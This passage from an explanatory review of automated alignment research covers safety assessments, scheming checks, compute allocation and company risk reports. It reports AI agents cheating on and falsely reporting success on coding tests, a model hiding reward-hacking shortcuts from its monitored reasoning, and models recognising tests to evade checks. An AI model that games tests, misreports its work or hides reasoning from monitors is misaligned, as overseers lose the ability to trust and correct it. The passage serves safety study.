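| Look for cheating | Searches every record but misses some cases | Close loopholes and disqualify results |
| Decide whether a model is safe enough to use | Supplies test results | Make the decision |

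The human steps can be quick. Wen and colleagues understood and checked the agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to devise them. They expect this work to become harder if agents optimise only for scores, because the methods may eventually be too strange for people to follow. A separate problem is that a good score may not mean that a model is aligned, and automation may make this worse.

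The automated steps also depend on quick experiments. Five agents can run 150 half-hour training attempts in 15 hours. But some failures may only appear after an AI has worked on a task for days. If each attempt took two days, the same search would take five agents two months. New models can arrive faster than that. Epoch AI tested one Claude model in October and its successor in November.

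## Could automated alignment research give false assurance?

Even if AI agents produce a great deal of alignment research, someone must still use it to decide whether the next model is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues (2026) argue that this decision could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. All four work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They fear that developers would gather a large body of convincing research, wrongly conclude from it that a dangerous system was safe, and deploy that system.

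### From research to a verdict

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Each agent helps people research how to align its successor, and people hand over more of the work with each round. A round ends with an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming. The assessment could be a long report or one person's judgement.

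To justify using the next agent, an assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If developers made a hundred assessments that each put the risk of scheming at 2%, about two of the hundred agents should turn out to be schemers. A mistake about one agent can also undermine the assessment of its successor, because the first agent will supply evidence for it. Suppose each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, independently of the others. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

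A programme like this could also fail because a scheming agent sabotages it, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, though in the second case developers would know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside to concentrate on errors that nobody notices. They count an agent as scheming only if it strategically pursues a hidden aim, so an agent that sometimes cheats on a test may still count as non-scheming.

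Errors can arise as soon as researchers try to measure alignment. A developer can't test whether a powerful AI would seize control by giving it a real opportunity, so researchers use measurable proxies for alignment, such as scores on honesty tests, signals inside the model, or experiments on weaker models. Capability researchers have an easier job. They can measure whether a model has become better at coding by how often its code works, while an alignment researcher with a good honesty score must still judge whether the model would be honest when it could gain by lying. Two proxies can also give different results, as when Anthropic's agents greatly improved a model's scores on deception benchmarks but improved its audit score much less.

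Bowkis and colleagues use Jan Leike's distinction between "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on what is correct, and "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't define a bus exactly. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. These may include interpreting a proxy, combining many uncertain results, and deciding which lines of research deserve more resources. Agents trained on human feedback will learn the judges' mistakes.

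### Why AI's errors may be harder to spot

People make errors in these tasks too, so an assessment written entirely by humans could also be wrong. But Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find, partly because training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of. The errors that remain after training will therefore tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a developer. An agent's papers contain 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch and penalise 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so training removes the same proportion of each.

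| | Errors in the papers | Reviewers find | Reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 74 | 26 |
| After training | 26 | 9 | 17 |

Reviewers find 88% fewer errors, while missing only 35% fewer. The research has improved, but a developer who judged it by the errors found would think it had improved much more. Training could also have a worse result, by teaching the agent to make its remaining errors more persuasive.

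Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. Reviewers could learn to check for revealing file names, but they would find it harder to notice when the writing style leaks information. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for people to see.

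Agents that share weights and training data are likely to repeat one another's mistakes, whereas human researchers have more varied backgrounds. Agents also produce far more work, which may push reviewers to read it quickly. In the longer run, the argument that a superintelligence is safe might depend on concepts that people don't have, and then reviewers couldn't check it however carefully they read.

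Errors in the measurement itself do the most damage. At present, people usually choose the score, such as the performance gap recovered, and agents try to raise it. If agents also begin to invent the scores, a flaw in one score will affect every later study that uses it.

Some of the evidence for these concerns comes from the companies' own tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from spring 2026 on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. The figures don't measure how often agents make errors that escape review in ordinary research, because these tasks couldn't be completed honestly and people caught the misbehaviour. Nobody has measured that rate, and Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate it, so they show that automated research could mislead its reviewers but not how likely this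 is.

Their points about training and shared weights are the most convincing, because both follow from how developers make these agents. Strange mistakes may become less of a problem as reviewers gain experience with them. Developers could also use AI reviewers, which don't get tired, but a reviewer built from the same model as the research agent may well share its weaknesses.

### Ten checks with one blind spot

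An overall assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because the studies may share an assumption. Suppose a developer initially estimates a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, then runs ten checks, and the model passes them all. An aligned model always passes a check, while a scheming one passes half the time.

If *m* is the chance that a scheming model passes every check, the remaining probability of scheming is:

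0.2 × *m* / (0.2 × *m* + 0.8)

If the checks are independent, *m* is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and the probability of scheming falls from 20% to 0.024%.

Now suppose that all ten checks assume the model can't tell a test from real use, and that there is a 10% chance that a scheming model can. If it can, it behaves well and passes all ten. If it can't, it passes each check independently with probability 4/9. A scheming model still passes any single check half the time, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5, so each check looks as good as before. But *m* is now 0.1 + 0.9 × (4/9)¹⁰, or just over 10%.

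| Checks passed | Probability of scheming, independent checks | Probability of scheming, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

After ten checks, the blind spot makes the risk about 100 times what the developer would calculate by treating the checks as independent. Ninety more checks of the same kind hardly reduce it. One check that didn't depend on fooling the model, and that also caught half of all schemers, would cut the risk to 1.2%. The developer therefore needs different kinds of checks, rather than more of the same kind, which automated research makes easy to add.

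Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. A shared assumption can also hold for one model but not the next. For example, if a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed this wouldn't happen would become unreliable at once.

A developer could try to simplify the problem by asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers. This would leave fewer connections between studies to consider, but the developer would have to trust the agent's choice.

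### A penalty that hid shortcuts

A training run at Google shows how a proxy for reward hacking can improve while the reward hacking itself gets worse. In reward hacking, a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model then used words connected with shortcuts 61% less often, so anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

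However, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report on the model, including a 26% increase in signs of shortcuts in its solutions. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

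Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, and the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, and it didn't involve an automated researcher. But an agent told to reduce reward hacking, whose score depended on the model's written reasoning, could easily have found the same penalty and reported success. Google could see the problem because shortcuts also left traces in the solutions. Scheming might leave no trace outside the written reasoning until the AI acted on its hidden aims.

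Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 disclosures, lists the exposure of models' reasoning to grading pressure among that company's lapses too. Assessments can also depend on properties that nobody has tested. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

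### How well can a company rule out misalignment today?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), an overall safety assessment, divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't discovered. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the details of how it trained the new models, and its alignment tests.

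Anthropic judges that each of these four reasons alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Its combined verdict is stronger, which makes sense if the reasons are at least partly independent. But Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would make the tests of the new models less informative, along with any experience with earlier models that came from similar tests. A mistake would be serious, because Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model does have this hidden, pervasive misalignment.

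In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. These ratings are not numbers, so nobody can check whether they are calibrated in the sense that Bowkis and colleagues require.

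In October, METR reviewed the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

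A low rating that depends on limited capabilities will not last as models improve. The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change while the company reviewed the text.

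In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different risk. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR more. In both cases, outsiders accepted Anthropic's conclusion but did not think its argument established it, so they have little reason to trust the same kind of argument when models become more dangerous.

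These reviews show that companies' current assessments have weaknesses that a few outside experts can find, though the reviews don't test automated alignment research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that the difficulty goes beyond any one report, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

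### Possible safeguards

Developers could start by giving AI agents tasks that can be checked objectively, as Carlsmith recommends. This would keep the hardest judgements away from the agents while people learned how far to trust them. But many tasks that seem objective also involve judgement. An agent that searches for dangerous behaviour in a model must decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret the model's response and what to report. Anyone who later combines the results will rely on these decisions, perhaps without knowing it.

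Some people hope that training on a growing range of checkable tasks will give agents good judgement in general. Models already write well, for instance, although good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing and train models to produce it, so this skill is not evidence that judgement will carry over to tasks that people judge badly. Even if judgement did carry over, developers would still need a way to confirm that it had.

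Researchers could test agents on research problems with known answers. They could give an agent the notes and code from a project that finished after the agent's training data ends, then see whether it reaches the right conclusions. Older models would be useful here because more research has appeared since their training. Researchers could also ask non-experts to judge technical work with an AI's help and compare their verdicts with those of experts. These experiments seem the most useful place to start because they could provide the missing figures on how often reviewers miss agents' errors.

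Training agents on known answers is less certain to work. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests very accurately, but if those tests don't measure honesty well, it will have learned only how models behave on flawed tests. Finished projects are also an unusual sample, because they include only work that people managed to complete and no examples of how to align a system more capable than any person.

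People could keep the conceptual questions, such as what a test measures and whether the overall evidence is good enough. Bowkis and colleagues expect this division of labour early on, but think people might later be more like a funding body that reads reports on research it could not have done. People also share biases, so keeping them in charge doesn't remove the problem of correlated errors.

Agents could help by dividing a large question into smaller ones. Someone would still have to decide, for example, how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one, and experts may disagree. The answers must then be combined. In a debate between two AI systems, a judge can check a chain of logical steps for one that fails. But a safety assessment consists of probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no oversight method that combines these satisfactorily.

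One proposal is for an agent to design a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. People would have much less to check, but if the original studies all shared a false assumption, the new ones could reproduce it.

Safety engineers in other fields already draw networks that show how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Researchers could use such a network to correct the calculation in the example of ten checks if somebody suspected that the model could recognise tests, but the network would not include a dependency that nobody had thought of.

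Other sciences recover from mistakes of this kind because later work exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. This correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, the observation that exposes the mistake could be a catastrophe.

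This is too pessimistic about current models, whose failures are often visible and survivable. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026, so the companies can still learn from mistakes. Whether those lessons will apply to much more capable models is unknown, and there may be little time to find out. In physics, 18 years passed between the experiment that did most to discredit the aether, in 1887, and Einstein's publication of the theory that replaced it, in 1905.

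## Does speeding up AI for alignment also speed up the danger?

Developers would have more time to correct mistakes in alignment research if it ran well ahead of capability research. Trying to arrange this is an example of differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. It means changing the order in which technologies arrive, not only their speed, so that protective ones come before the dangers they protect against. A government might, for instance, fund rapid vaccine production before funding tools that make viruses easier to engineer. Both may arrive eventually whatever the government does, but the tools can do less harm if rapid vaccine production comes first.

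AI agents can speed up both alignment research and the research that leads to dangerous AI, which makes it harder to control which finishes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI is 24 months away at today's pace, while the alignment work needed to make it safe will take 30 months.

| Speed-up of alignment research | Speed-up of capability research | Alignment work finished after | Dangerous AI arrives after |
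|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30 months | 24 months |
| 2 times | 2 times | 15 months | 12 months |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 15 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 times | None | 25 months | 24 months |

Speeding up alignment and capability research equally doesn't change which finishes first. In the third row, alignment finishes first even though capability research is also faster. In the last row, capability research is no faster, but alignment still finishes a month late. With these numbers, alignment finishes first if its speed-up is more than 1.25 times (30/24) that of capability research. A project can therefore be worthwhile despite some spillover, which is the capability gain that safety research produces as a side effect.

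However, spillover leaves less time before dangerous AI arrives, and some alignment work needs that time. Suppose 18 of the 30 months of alignment work go to long experiments that AI cannot shorten. Doubling the speed of the rest would finish the work in 24 months, just in time if capability research kept its old pace. With the spillover in the third row, dangerous AI would arrive four months before the work was done.

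### The same agents can do both

An AI that can do alignment research can usually do capability research too. Someone could turn the system in Anthropic's August study into one for capability research by replacing its deception benchmark with a programming benchmark and changing little else. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use AI, OpenAI defends building an automated AI researcher partly on the grounds that it could also work on alignment. OpenAI adds that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and cannot assume that safety will keep pace.

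This is a good objection to making agents better at research in general for the sake of alignment, but a much weaker one to using agents that already exist. Companies built those agents mainly to write code and improve models, and assigning some of them to alignment doesn't make them more capable. It also leaves less compute for capability research. The difficult cases are projects that adapt agents to alignment by teaching them skills that are also useful outside it.

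### Three kinds of alignment work

Cotton-Barratt argues that the answer depends on which alignment work AI takes over. In November 2026 he distinguished empirical research, conceptual research and direct work, and he thinks people should track the three separately.

Empirical research means designing and running experiments toward a chosen goal. For example, an agent might test how the amount of training on honest answers affects a model's honesty in other situations. Automating this work requires agents that can plan experiments, write code and interpret results, which are almost exactly the skills that capability research needs. Companies are already building such agents, so Cotton-Barratt expects the automation to come anyway and doesn't see speeding it up as a priority. He would rather prepare what the agents will lack, especially better measures of alignment for them to optimize.

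Those measures belong to conceptual research, which also covers what alignment means and how to achieve it. This research is harder to automate because there is no reliable sign of progress to train on. Cotton-Barratt thinks speeding up its automation is probably good, if people can do it. He calls it "somewhat fraught", because AI that is good at theory would also help with some dangerous technologies. But he thinks that AI able to do conceptual alignment research well would more or less complete the task, since it could set up the automation of the other two kinds and work out how far to trust the results.

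Direct work is the engineering that makes a particular AI system more aligned, as distinct from empirical research. AI can already do some of this work, such as grading another model's answers during training or looking for faults in training data. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, chose training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Doing more would require ways to use AI labour in training, and data that improve a model's judgement about what makes another model aligned. Direct work probably overlaps less with capability research than experiments do, but there is some overlap. For instance, an agent that finds loopholes in training tasks also improves ordinary training, because a model learns less when it gets a good score by cheating.

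Cotton-Barratt lists ways to speed up direct work, including designs that give an AI a more active part in its own alignment. In the most extreme version, an AI that already cared about being aligned would reflect on each change to itself and accept those that made it more aligned. He acknowledges how hard it would be to know that the AI had started with good enough aims. A scheming AI could use the process to protect its own aims. Even if direct work succeeded with one model, developers might not know whether the same methods would work on the next.

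His division explains why two people can disagree about "automating alignment" while agreeing on most of the facts. One may be thinking of experiments, where agents are improving quickly and extra effort matters little, while the other may be thinking of conceptual work, where agents are weak and extra effort could matter a great deal.

### Which research speeds up first?

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, AI makes capability research ten times faster in 2030, but does the same for alignment research only in 2032, because alignment needs new concepts and has few clear signs of success. By 2032, capability researchers have made twenty years of progress at the old pace, and alignment researchers little more than two. In the second world, alignment research speeds up first. Capability research is limited by compute and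 gains little from extra labour, so safety researchers solve important problems before anyone urgently needs the solutions. The argument depends only on which field speeds up first, not on the dates, which now look late beside forecasts for 2027.

To estimate which world is more likely, the forecaster scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors. A score of 10 means the factor makes the area very easy to speed up with AI. The table gives the average for each group and how much each factor adds to capability research's lead in the final score.

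| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capability research | Effect on capability's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Labour, not compute, is the limit | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Little risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
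| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Overall | | 5.2 | 6.5 | +1.24 |

Capability research benefits most from feedback, but a lack of compute limits it more than it limits theoretical alignment research. A thousand extra AI researchers can't test a thousand ideas for training large models without the chips to run the experiments, while a thousand AIs working on theory need few chips beyond those they run on.

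These two effects nearly cancel out, so the lead over safety research comes mostly from smaller factors, such as the need for new insight. The result still isn't very sensitive to the weights, since the weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 before safety research caught up. The scores are less certain, because they combine one person's judgement with ratings from chatbots. The two groups' scores also overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.9, ahead of improvements to the initial training of large models at 5.4, while alignment theory comes last with 4.0.

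It is unclear how long compute will limit capability research. OpenAI expects compute may become a more important limit as AI removes others, though METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year. Agents that make training more efficient also loosen the limit, because researchers can run more experiments on the same chips.

A reader of the forecast pointed out that all five capability areas involve improving today's kind of language model. These models are based on a design called the transformer, which was the kind of new idea that AI has trouble producing. The forecaster agreed that the prediction would be much less relevant if more advanced AI required another such idea. Capability research would then have a conceptual bottleneck too, and alignment researchers might have more time. But current methods are still producing rapid progress, so it would be unwise to count on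 this.

### How automated is capability research already?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published measurements of how much of their research AI does. The measurements include safety research, but most of the research measured probably makes models more capable.

OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish, without human help, the research tasks that staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November results. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The true improvement would be larger if researchers trusted agents with harder tasks of the same length, and smaller if they learned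 which tasks to keep for themselves.

Success also depends heavily on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. The second figure counts somewhat against the forecast above, in which efficiency in training and running models is among the easiest areas to speed up. A clear measure of success apparently doesn't make a task easy for agents, at least when the code has to work inside a large and complicated system.

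Anthropic measured who does the work rather than how often it succeeds. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

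Using Claude to grade Claude could introduce errors, though probably not enough to explain such a large rise. The threshold could also exaggerate the rise, because if many tasks were just short of being led by AI in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past it. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't translate directly into speed. Even if that 26% took no time and the rest went at its old pace, the work would go only 1.35 times faster. A larger speed-up would have to come partly from the tasks on which Claude and the staff work together.

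The work that people still do matters for alignment too. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output, and that people still choose priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. So capability research also depends on judgement that AI does not yet supply, though it has more ways to progress without that judgement than alignment research does.

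AI is improving at some of this judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next experiment in an existing project is much easier than deciding whether the project measures alignment. Still, the result suggests that some of the skills needed for conceptual research will improve without special effort from alignment researchers.

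There is also some evidence that part of the new effort goes to safety research. OpenAI found that contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracks. It attributes this to new hires, staff who moved into safety, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving its agents. The count roughly measures where researchers directed their effort, not whether AI made each of them faster, so we can't tell from it which world OpenAI is in.

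### Proposals for changing the order

Cotton-Barratt suggests several ways to automate conceptual research. People could collect examples of good research for training, get more information out of existing research data, or build software that helps models reason through theoretical problems. They could also create benchmarks for conceptual ability, or describe good ones for others to build. One objection is that most of this would improve AI in general. For example, a model that has learned to find hidden flaws in safety arguments will probably also find flaws in plans for training a more capable model.

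Whether the benefit outweighs the spillover depends on how much each field needs the ability in question. Suppose conceptual work takes up 60% of the time in alignment research and 10% in capability research, with experiments taking the rest. The formula for partial automation then gives these results:

| What AI makes twice as fast | Alignment speed-up | Capability speed-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
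| Conceptual work | 1.43 times | 1.05 times | 1.36 |
| Experiments | 1.25 times | 1.82 times | 0.69 |

In the example at the start, alignment needed a ratio above 1.25 to come first. Faster conceptual work would be enough, while faster experiments would make matters worse. This supports Cotton-Barratt's priorities, but only narrowly. If conceptual work took up 30% of capability research, the ratio from speeding it up would fall to about 1.21, which is too low. Nobody has measured these shares, and measuring them would be a useful project. The calculation also assumes that the AI's conceptual work is sound, which people would find hard to check.

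Some training data would be more specific to alignment. The two-worlds forecaster suggests that safety researchers publish their notes and failed experiments, and record their discussions, because models have less safety research to learn from. Most of this would do little to make models more capable. But notes on how to catch a deceptive model could help a later model avoid detection, so researchers would have to keep those notes out of public training data.

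The forecaster most favors safety researchers building their own tools for automation now, while admitting a significant risk of speeding up capability research too. This seems to conflict with Cotton-Barratt's view that empirical automation needs no extra effort, but even when agents can run experiments, somebody has to make safety datasets easy for them to use, connect the software and fix what breaks. Companies have strong incentives to do this for capability research and weaker ones for safety. Tools that only connect existing agents to safety problems are therefore worth building, even if better agents are coming anyway. General software for managing research agents is a worse choice, because any company could use it to improve its models.

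Another proposal is to give more safety problems a clear score, since safety research is furthest behind on feedback. The August study shows how quickly agents can make progress once they have such a score. But Cotton-Barratt warns that developers may become better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. In that case, agents that pursued the best available score could produce a less aligned system than developers would get by training it according to their best guess. Scores are most useful for well-understood failures, where people can check improvements in several independent ways.

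Companies could also change the order by controlling who uses a new model first. The forecaster suggests reserving it for safety research for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. If the model made safety research ten times faster, researchers could do ten months of ordinary work in that month. The spillover would be small, because the proposal changes only how people use an ability that already exists.

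Recent experience at OpenAI suggests that capability research would not stop during that month. In August 2026 the company restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments, because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers put more chips into other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those restrictions were meant for security, but a month reserved for safety research could well have the same effect, with capability researchers carrying on with older models unless the company also decided what they could do with the compute.

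## Who should give up compute for safety research?

A company that wants more compute for safety research can take it from capability research or from its customers. Cutting capability research also slows the approach of dangerous AI, but it delays the better models customers would have used, so customers lose something either way. The economist Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, compares the two sources in the model of compute mentioned earlier. Taking compute from customers sacrifices less under his main assumptions, but taking it from capability research sacrifices less under others that are about as plausible, including some that fit Anthropic's accounts. Unless customers make a large sacrifice, how early the company uses the compute matters more than where it comes from.

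### How the model works

The model follows one company until the end of the takeoff period, the "endpoint". The company starts out using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If it keeps these shares, which Gan calls "full speed", it reaches the endpoint in 18 months, with a 75% probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI on the way.

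Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the endpoint:

monthly gain in capability = φ(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

Here *x* is the share of compute used for capability research, and *K* is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. Because of the square root, doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute. The factor φ(*F*) is the help researchers get from AI, which grows tenfold over the takeoff period.

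Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*:

monthly gain in safety knowledge = σ × (½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%))

The safety share is *s*, and σ, which the model sets at 0.086, is the knowledge gained in a month at the starting share of 5%. Knowledge, *S*, is measured by the protection it gives, and every 0.69 added to it halves the danger from all later models. A company that stays at 5% gains that much about every eight months.

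The danger is a hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet:

monthly hazard = (*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × monthly gain in capability) × e^(−*S*)

State risk, *h*, comes from using a model of a given capability. It grows with the time spent at each level, because the model gets new opportunities to escape control every month. Step risk, *k*, comes from training a stronger model whose aims nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. Safety knowledge reduces both risks in the same proportion.

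If *H* is the sum of the monthly hazards, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%. Halving the hazard in every month would lower *H* to 0.69 and the probability to 50%. The probability falls by less than half because a company that avoids one disaster may still run into another.

A regulator chooses the shares that minimize this probability, within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could otherwise catch up. Customers also may not lose more than a set amount of service, which in most of the calculations is 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The value of service is the square root of compute times model quality, so customers who lose a fifth of their compute lose about a tenth of the value.

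### Why halving research costs only four months

Suppose the company cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its compute. If speed were proportional to compute and the company never bought more chips, the 18 months would become 36. With the square root, research runs at 71% of its old speed and takes 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months. Growing compute reduces the delay further:

1. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. The research effort a full-speed company has accumulated by month *t* is therefore proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1.
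2. At month 18 this equals 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83, which is the effort it takes to reach the endpoint. AI's growing help does not change that amount, because the help depends on the capability reached and not on the date.
3. A company working at 1/√2 of the speed must wait until 2^(*t*/12) − 1 reaches 1.83 × √2, or 2.59.
4. Then 2^(*t*/12) is 3.59, so *t* is 12 × log₂(3.59), or 22.1 months.

The delay is 4.1 months, because the slowed company does more of its work later, when it has more chips. Very deep cuts still cause long delays. Lifland and colleagues give an example in which a company must use 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety, which leaves 5% for capability research. By the same formula, that company would finish 15 months late. If its safety work had spillover worth another 5% of compute, as they assume, the delay would be about 10 months.

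### Why doubling safety compute raises learning by a fifth

If the safety share rises from 5% to 10%, the bracket in the knowledge equation becomes ½ + ½ × √2, or 1.21. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes, for example, from studying models the company already has in use, so this half does not change. The other half rises by 41%. To double the learning, the company would have to raise the safety share ninefold, to 45%, which would leave customers with 5%.

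This equation makes two pessimistic assumptions about safety research. It uses safety's share of compute rather than the amount, so a company that stays at 5% learns no faster after 18 months, even though it has eight times as much safety compute. When Gan lets safety research benefit from the growing total, the full-speed risk falls from 75% to 59%. The model also assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as productive but leaves σ unchanged. That is realistic if automated alignment research disappoints, but if agents sped up alignment research as much as capability research, safety knowledge would grow faster than it does in the model.

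### What each source costs

If capability research stays at 50% of the company's compute, the limit on lost service determines how much compute customers can give up. They must keep 88.5% of the value of their service, which takes 0.885² × 45%, or 35.2%, of the compute. The compute they give up raises the safety share to 14.8%. Each level of capability still arrives on its original date, but the company knows more about safety by then.

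Suppose the regulator wants one more percentage point of compute for safety research. Taking it from capability research has the same direct benefit as taking it from customers, but it also delays each new level. The delay gives knowledge more time to build up, which lowers the hazard. It also keeps the company at each level for longer, which adds state risk. In the main version of the model, the extra learning time has more than five times the effect of the longer exposure, so a point from capability research cuts the hazard by 25% more than a point from customers.

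That advantage depends on safety research being productive. If safety work produced less than about 16% as much knowledge as Gan assumes, the harm from longer exposure would outweigh the benefit of extra learning time, and moving a point of compute from customers would reduce the hazard more than moving one from capability research. If safety work produced no knowledge, moving compute to it from capability research would raise the risk.

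What customers lose also depends on where the compute comes from. Taking a percentage point of compute from customers reduces their service until the endpoint. Taking it from capability research delays the endpoint by 0.11 months, or about three days, and customers get better models later along the way. The company also has to wait longer before it can stop capability research and give that compute to customers. This delay matters more if customers can use more of that compute. If they can use all of it, their share jumps to 95% at the endpoint, with safety research keeping 5%. If they can use none of it, their share is 45%, as it was at the start.

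| Source of one more point for safety | Fall in total hazard | Service lost | Fall in hazard per 1% of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
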